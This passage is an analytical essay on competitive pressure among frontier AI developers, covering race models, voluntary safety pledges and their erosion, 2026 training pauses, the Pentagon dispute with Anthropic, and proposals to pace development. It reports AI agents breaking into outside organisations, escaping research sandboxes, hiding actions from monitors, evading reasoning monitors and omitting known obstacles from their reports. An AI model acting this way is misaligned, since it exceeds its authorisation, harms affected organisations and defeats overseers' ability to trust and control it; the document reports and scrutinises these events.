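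In the middle range here, each firm wants to do what its rival does, whereas in the table each wanted to do the opposite. One careful firm makes the world safer in the table, because each firm that races adds to the danger, but in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models only the most advanced firm matters. To match those models, the illustration can set the chance of disaster at 20 percent whenever at least one firm races. Against a racing rival, a firm then gets 40 − 0.2*D* by racing and 8 − 0.2*D* by holding back, so no amount of concern about disaster makes holding back alone worthwhile. But if the rival holds back, holding back too is the better choice once *D* passes about 128, far below the earlier figure of 400. In this version, an appeal that reaches both firms at once can succeed much more easily, but an appeal to only one of them achieves nothing.

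In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm also suspects that the other may be the type that never stops. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster strikes. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can make matters worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

### Pressures inside a company

Each firm in these models is a single decision-maker that wants profit and perhaps fears disaster. Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who spoke at the presentation of Leo's encyclical, described a wider range of motives in his speech, published as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical* (2026). He named the pressure to stay commercially viable and at the frontier of research, geopolitical pressure, and "the older, plainer pressures of pride and ambition". He said these would always influence people like him, however sincere their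 intentions.

He wanted outside scrutiny from informed critics and "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend", but he didn't ask for a law or a slower pace. Critics can make a broken promise more embarrassing, but by his own account the incentives would remain. He also has a large personal stake in those incentives, since Fortune (2026) describes him as a billionaire.

Investors are the most obvious source of commercial pressure. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) points to the companies' multi-billion-dollar valuations and rising pay, and argues that fierce competition can distort the costs and benefits of developing AI responsibly. Valuations that large depend on expected growth, so many investors would regret keeping their shares if a company paused for long.

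Employees often want the same thing as investors because they own shares. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which had a duty to humanity rather than to shareholders, dismissed Sam Altman. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire him and anyone who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them expected to sell shares soon at a valuation of about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days. The board had not given safety as its reason, and many employees were no doubt loyal to him, so the episode wasn't a clear test of whether money outweighs conscience. But it showed that employees who were free to join a competitor could make a board with full legal authority reverse its decision.

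Staff can also push a company towards restraint. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a protest against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. The protest changed Google's conduct, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, including Palantir, much as one careful firm in the example leaves most of the market to its rival.

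Government contracts have since become more important to frontier developers. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The money is modest for companies of that size, but the contracts also bring influence and a reputation for serving the national interest. A company that wants to refuse some military uses has to consider that three competitors already work for the same customer.

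The belief that a careful company must stay in the lead is perhaps the hardest pressure to resist. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was concerned about AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", but also that it had to be at the cutting edge to have any influence on the outcome. Anthropic has long justified building frontier models with a similar argument, that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front.

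This belief can turn a moral appeal into a reason to race. Suppose a firm thinks that disaster is 20 percent likely if it leaves the field to a reckless rival, but only 15 percent likely if it competes and takes half the market. If *D* is the loss from a disaster, the firm expects to get 42.5 − 0.15*D* by racing and 8 − 0.2*D* by holding back. The advantage of racing is 34.5 + 0.05*D*, so the worse its leaders think a disaster would be, the faster they will want to go.

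The founders of several AI companies have each believed they would be more careful than their rivals. Altman and Musk helped start OpenAI partly because they worried about Google's control of advanced AI. Amodei, Olah and others left OpenAI to found Anthropic, partly over disagreements about safety, and Musk later founded xAI as an alternative to both. Any of them could be right about a particular rival, but they cannot all be the most careful, and each new company added a competitor to the race its founders feared.

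### When caution pays

The worked example assumes that a careful firm loses nearly all its customers, which is sometimes roughly true. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which researchers from many countries wrote for governments, notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. But a bank or a hospital may prefer the supplier with the better safety record. If the careful firm in the example kept 37 of the market instead of 10, holding back would be the better choice whatever its rival did, even at *D* = 100.

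*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which safety has commercial value. A developer supplies a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers. Competition between the agencies generally makes them invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profits. The developer may still invest too little, because the agencies receive part of the benefit of its work.

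That is an exception to the idea that competition always erodes safety, but it doesn't cover the dangers behind most of the 2026 appeals. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks and studies smaller, frequent failures that customers can notice. A travel agency can switch suppliers after an embarrassing answer, but it can't easily tell whether a developer keeps its most capable agents properly isolated during tests, and it might not pay extra for that even if it could tell. When the victims aren't customers, as with people whose faces appear in AI-generated sexual images, the developer has even less commercial reason to care.

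Liability can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, but the race models mostly leave it out. Suppose the law in the example allows racing but makes any firm that raced pay damages after a disaster. A firm that races alone faces a 10 percent chance of disaster, so the damages would have to exceed 240 to deter it. That is more than twice the value of the whole market, and the firm would owe it just after losing its share. A fine for racing itself could be a tenth as large if the regulator always caught offenders. Compulsory insurance could cover part of the damages.

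Some critics deny that the race to AGI is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better for each side whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that advocates of racing overestimate the benefits and underestimate the dangers. If so, *D* is already above 400 and the companies are mistaken about their own interests. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay from August 2026 by a philosophy teacher, lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom with sliders. This is sensible, because an executive who puts the danger near zero faces different expected payoffs from one who puts it at 50 percent.

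*Against racing to AGI* also argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The table leaves this out because it treats the rival's choice as fixed. If a rival would copy whatever a firm did, the firm would be choosing between 47 and 20, and it should hold back even at *D* = 100. But this requires the rival to see the slowdown, believe that it will last, and not be tempted to take the 71 instead.

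## What have AI companies promised on their own, and what did they do?

If the race models are roughly right, companies can be expected to keep promises that don't put them at a competitive disadvantage and rewrite those that do. Frontier developers have made enough public promises since 2023 to check this, as long as the wording is specific enough. If a company promises to stop training under a stated condition, observers can check whether it did, but nobody can show that a company failed to "prioritise safety".

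### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more joined in September, and Apple joined a year later. They promised, among other things, to let insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (*red-teaming*), to protect unreleased *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to publish reports on what their models can do. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same issues took effect.

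The July text covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Read literally, it did not apply to a model slightly weaker than the best one on sale. Other parts were too broad to break. One commitment included "advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children", with no minimum for any of them.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored each case separately and agreed on 76 percent of cases. The whole team settled the rest.

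The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple scored lowest with 13. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps promote the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. The average for protecting model weights was about 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

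These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that guards its model weights well but doesn't disclose how gets a zero, though such secrecy can be sensible. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. The scoring was generous elsewhere. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the commitments changed what companies did. The study is therefore stronger evidence that nobody could check whether companies kept their promises than that companies broke them.

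Later promises to governments were more specific. At the UK's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

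At a summit in Seoul the following month, 16 companies signed the commitments set out in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Each also promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and, if it could not keep the risk below them, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

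That clause is far stronger than anything in the White House text, because it specifies an action and a condition for it. But each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. Signing also didn't guarantee a serious safety framework. The French developer Mistral signed in Seoul, and two years later a panel of experts gave its framework an F.

### What Google and OpenAI wrote about rivals

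Google's best-known promise came out of the staff protest against Project Maven. In June 2018 it published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

Google deleted the list on 4 February 2025, after almost seven years. Its new principles refer to "appropriate human oversight" and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, attributed the change to "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", in which they thought democracies should lead. Under the old wording, an outsider who learned of a contract to build a weapon could have said that Google had broken its word, but it's hard to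 think of a lawful contract that would clearly break the new principles.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, for the case in which another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards more protective.

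A conditional promise like this can be as good as an unconditional one, because a firm that announces in advance that it will match a rival's racing gives the rival a reason not to start. But OpenAI alone decides whether a competitor's safeguards are "comparable", and it does so while losing customers to that competitor. If several companies have such clauses, one company's carelessness can also release all the others from their promises.

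### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the most demanding promise of any frontier developer. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, each a set of safeguards for models of a given capability. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards.

Some of this worked. Anthropic (2026), reviewing the policy's first two and a half years, says it forced the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, and laws in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish such documents. The voluntary policy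 thus served as a model for legislation, which may be its most lasting effect.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which contains no such promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists in one column the measures the company will take whatever others do, and in another those it thinks the whole industry needs. Anthropic writes of the measures in the second column that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

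The gap between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it promises to do itself is largest for AI that could do the work of a top research team. Anthropic thinks any developer of such a system should make a strong argument that not even users backed by leading states could cause a catastrophe with it. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, and published reports that at least one outside expert will review. These commitments are substantive, but the company could meet all of them without being able to make that argument.

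Anthropic's main reason is the collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This resembles the version of the two-firm example in which one firm racing is as dangerous as both racing, so holding back alone achieves nothing. Anthropic added that its own test results were too ambiguous to trigger a public alarm. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were out before the results came in. Meanwhile, the US government had lost interest in safety rules, and some planned safeguards may be impossible without government help. The think tank RAND, for instance,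 judged that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Its expert reviewers called this "moving goalposts" and thought it had undermined safety frameworks generally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the companies' voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

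The timing counts most against Anthropic. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one before that happened. It admits in the new policy that the situation it fears, in which it stops while reckless competitors carry on, "has not yet arisen". A reader of the 2023 version could reasonably have thought the company was committing to pause in exactly that situation. Earlier versions did warn that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if rivals lacked them, but few people outside the field would have noticed.

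In Anthropic's defence, it considered keeping the promise and quietly defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit. It also kept some commitments that apply when it can be confident that other developers are doing the same, and it added outside review, which the old promise largely lacked. Relying on any particular sentence in the new policy would still be risky, since Anthropic had revised it four more times by 8 July.

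### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, so it isn't neutral. But the grades in its index come from seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

 The experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey.

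| Company | Overall grade | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers what a company has done to keep AI from escaping human control. Wang and colleagues checked only whether a company had published evidence of an action, while these experts also judged whether the action was good enough, which is partly a matter of opinion. The two studies still rank the top companies similarly, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ahead of Meta. The failing grades went to one American, one Chinese and one European company, so weak safety practice isn't confined to one country.

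### The pauses of 2026

Within weeks of the index, OpenAI paused some training, which was roughly what it had been accused of no longer promising to do. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at that date. Other research continued, including smaller training runs.

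OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitored. Spending that much suggests that OpenAI wanted more than good publicity.

Another cause, besides the break-in, was OpenAI's conclusion on 7 August that Astra, its next model, might have reached Critical, the highest danger level in its Preparedness Framework, for hacking. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. It then paused many uses of Astra, wrote stricter security requirements, and let work resume where it judged that those requirements were met. That is close to what it had promised, although OpenAI set the standard and decided when it had met it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*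 (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August, it announced that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In September a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally with tools. Later that month it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

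Most of this restraint followed an accident by days or weeks. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of principle, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before the public had seen the model do anything wrong. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, since business customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. None of the pauses was a clean test of principle, which would require a long, expensive stop that no accident prompted and no customer wanted.

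Acting after an accident still has some value. Companies in other industries have hidden accidents and carried on, while OpenAI published an account of its own accident. But the pauses don't show that a company would stop for a danger that hadn't yet embarrassed it, and the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" had mainly such dangers in mind.

### What happened after October

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, as ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. During the pause, it set teams of AI agents to break out of its research systems. They succeeded in several ways, using previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in OpenAI's settings. The company fixed these, cut its models off from the internet and told the makers of the affected software. It found no escape route that agents could easily use without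 its monitors detecting them.

Outsiders could confirm only part of this. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year, which found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed everything affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

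On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, 75 days after the first Astra model began reaching customers. Bloomberg noted that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI had shelved one version, which delayed an update by weeks but left the company in the competition.

It's unclear how far GPT-6.2 Astra fixed the faults of GPT-6.1, which OpenAI held back. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new models behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". That sounds close to one of the reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. In some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI compared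 GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, the September model, rather than with GPT-6.1, so it may be better than GPT-6.1 and still worse than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing results that make its product look worse, but it alone decided that those results were good enough.

### When the government objected to a company's limits

Anthropic's hardest test came from the Pentagon, which was already using its models on classified networks under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, and argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out.

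On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei until that Friday to agree, and threatened to cancel the company's contract and label it a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for companies that might expose military systems to sabotage. Amodei answered that the company could not "in good conscience" accept. When the deadline passed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. It also threatened Anthropic's business with other military suppliers.

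Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Sam Altman said it contained similar limits on surveillance and the use of force, though OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had refused. As with Project Maven, one company's refusal mainly shifted the work to another company.

Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its speech. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while the case over it continued.

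Leo XIV's supporters should take the Pentagon's argument seriously. If private companies shouldn't choose the values of systems that affect everyone, it is odd to let Anthropic decide how an elected government defends the country. The reply is that a supplier may decline to sell something without governing anybody, and that Congress had passed no law on either use that the company could defer to. Amodei's position on weapons was also narrower than the Pope's. He argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which leaves open the use of more reliable AI in them later.

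The limits Anthropic defended cover less than many people would assume. Reports linked its model to an American strike in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 schoolgirls. Krishan (2026) recounts in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not know how the military had used the system, but said such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human made the final decision. If even he can't find out what happened, nobody outside the military can tell whether Anthropic's limits are being respected.

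The government sometimes pressed for more limits, too. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that by July it had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to restrict access to new models because of the models' capabilities. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" so that officials could assess it. The administration evidently objected to a company setting limits on the state, rather than to restraint in general.

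### Which promises held

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Precision | Outside check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House: report what models can do | Very low | Fairly high | Anyone can read the reports | All 16 companies did |
| White House: protect model weights | Moderate | Low | None | 11 of 16 published no evidence |
| Google: no AI weapons | Lost defence contracts | High | Staff and journalists | Deleted after almost seven years |
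| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | Potentially its place at the frontier | Clear action, unclear trigger | Little | Dropped before it was needed |
| OpenAI: halt at the Critical level | Weeks of delay | Clear action, standard left to OpenAI | Partial | Largely kept |
| Anthropic: two limits on military use | A contract and a government blacklisting | High | None once the model is in classified use | Held against the Pentagon's demand |

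The sacrifice each promise required explains much of this, but not all of it. Anthropic kept its military limits, although they were among the promises that required the most sacrifice. The limits were precise, and the Pentagon was publicly demanding that Anthropic drop them, so the company couldn't retreat unnoticed. Google faced no such demand when it edited its principles. The kind of sacrifice probably matters too, because refusing a customer loses revenue but doesn't stop a company from training its next model, whereas an open-ended pause would. No frontier developer has yet kept a promise that took it out of the race for more than a few weeks.

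Precise wording helped less than one might expect. Google's ban was clear, which may have been one reason the company deleted it. But the clear wording made the retreat visible, because critics could quote the old text beside the new. The vaguest White House commitments contained nothing definite for a company to retreat from.

Six promises are too few to separate these influences, and outside checking has hardly been tried. In September Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This could be more useful than another threshold, because someone outside the company would know when it had broken a promise. But each company still chooses which evaluators to admit and can ask them to leave.

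## Could competing companies agree to slow down together?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) asked rival companies to coordinate limits on their pace of development, and democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. If this coordination worked, no company could justify racing by saying that a rival would race anyway. The only part of his plan that Anthropic could carry out alone was admitting outside evaluators.

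### What Amodei proposed

Amodei had become convinced that the industry was moving too fast because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He expects that with today's models, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

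He did not ask anyone to stop training models. His plan has three parts:

- Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines how the company trains its models. Some bank supervisors already work this way, alongside the bank's own staff.
- Developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
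- The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик* lists four levels of ambition that Amodei described for agreements between governments. Governments could ban plainly dangerous uses of AI, test models jointly before release, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, or slow down or pause development generally. He considers a general slowdown unlikely any time soon. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he described a speed limit on self-improvement as at the very edge of what is possible and compared it with the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles.

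Amodei's plan for coordination between companies is partly a substitute for a law he would rather have. He had written that regulation would be the most effective way to set a pace, because it would also bind companies unwilling to cooperate. Critics still took the plan as a bid for self-regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

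### Who accepted which part

Sam Altman agreed the same day that the industry should pace itself, and promised evaluators employee-like access to OpenAI. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities is a much weaker restraint than slowing research, since a company could use the withheld model to build the next one. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

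Mark Zuckerberg did not join them. ETV Bharat reported in September that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, made a similar argument in ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, saying that a company shouldn't release a product if it isn't confident the product is safe. This advice would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because it happened during a test and mostly involved an unreleased model.

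None of these executives committed his company to any particular speed.

### What the companies had done by December

Six days after the essay, Anthropic announced that its first evaluator would be the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic would pay for Accenture's work directly, although it thought pooled or government money should fund it in the long run. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with frontier developers. Accenture already had a business group that helps clients adopt Anthropic's models, so it's hard to see how it could meet that condition.

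METR is a better test of the idea because it uses its own funding. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. The finding supports Amodei's worry, though it probably did not hurt Anthropic's standing with investors.

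Some conservatives doubt METR's independence. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that METR gets part of its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside the company for four months. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of what Altman promised.

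By the end of November, no companies had agreed on a pace, so Anthropic slowed down a little by itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of self-improvement and pace the frontier generally. In the meantime, according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic put off the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. It also barred each new frontier model from helping to improve later ones for 14 days. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay, which makes it more voluntary than most of the pauses earlier in the year.

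Anthropic adopted a waiting period between a sixth and a quarter as long as the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended. Google doesn't seem to have waited. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post hostile to Amodei's plan, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang signed it, along with Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The one-page text, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes almost in full, commits each company to four layers of control:

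1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also ensures that they don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
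4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and acknowledged that governments might later turn the four steps into law.

Each company chooses its own auditor. There is no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard's *US AI accord*), so two companies could pass audits of very different difficulty. The text does not define how strong controls must be to count as "robust". If an auditor finds that the controls have failed, the company must fix them but may keep training in the meantime. The lack of a limit on pace may explain why Zuckerberg signed. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, and neither did the founder of Amazon (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only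 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

When a reporter asked Trump whether the accord was binding, he answered, "I think it's morally binding," according to Common Dreams' *As Dangerous As It Is Absurd* (2026). That makes the accord close to a moral appeal that the companies have signed.

The accord may still have some legal force. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against companies that deceive the public, could punish a signatory for breaking its commitments. This would work best against a clearly false claim, such as a company saying it has an outside auditor when it doesn't. It would be much harder to prove in court that a company's controls weren't robust.

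In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia accepted another voluntary text, the ten Dumfries House Principles on responsible development, which grew out of a meeting hosted by King Charles III, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

### Why an agreement on pace might be illegal

The Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If the only three bakers in a town agree to bake fewer loaves, customers pay more for bread because the bakers have stopped competing. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that an agreement between AI companies to delay new models could likewise count as a restriction on output or innovation. A company that violates the act can face a criminal fine of $100 million, an executive can go to prison for up to ten years, and injured customers can sue for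 three times their losses.

Good intentions are a weak legal defence for an agreement between competitors. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal in themselves, and judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a rule that stopped members of an engineers' society from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous, and left such exceptions to Congress.

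There are good reasons for this suspicion. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of agreeing, through a joint research programme, to delay equipment that cut exhaust pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. An outsider would have had trouble distinguishing their cooperation from sincere joint research.

Even without an antitrust exemption, each company may pause on its own, and companies may lobby together for a law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also gives joint research ventures some protection. In an antitrust case, courts must weigh a venture's benefits, and a venture that has notified the government pays only for actual losses rather than three times as much. But the act does not allow competitors to agree to hold products back.

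The Justice Department can also state that it doesn't intend to challenge a particular plan. This would reassure executives, but it wouldn't stop customers or state governments from suing. Congress could protect the companies from all three by passing an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse", and a loosely written one could let companies fix prices or divide up customers while claiming to discuss safety. Congress could limit that danger by covering only specified delays, requiring officials to attend the talks and setting an expiry date.

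An antitrust exemption would make an agreement legal, but it wouldn't make any company join or keep it. The two firms in the race described earlier could discuss their payoffs, but the payoffs would be the same. Cartels face this problem too, because each member gains by secretly selling more than its share. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), a review by Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow, found that cartels last about five years on average, though many collapse much sooner. A legal agreement on AI would have an advantage over these cartels because outsiders could inspect it openly. A law that imposed the same waiting period on every developer would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything.

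### Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Canadian producers started a programme called Responsible Care the next year. The main American trade association adopted it in 1988 and required its members to take part. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and handling chemicals safely. For years they mostly assessed themselves, with no outside inspection and no real penalty for falling short.

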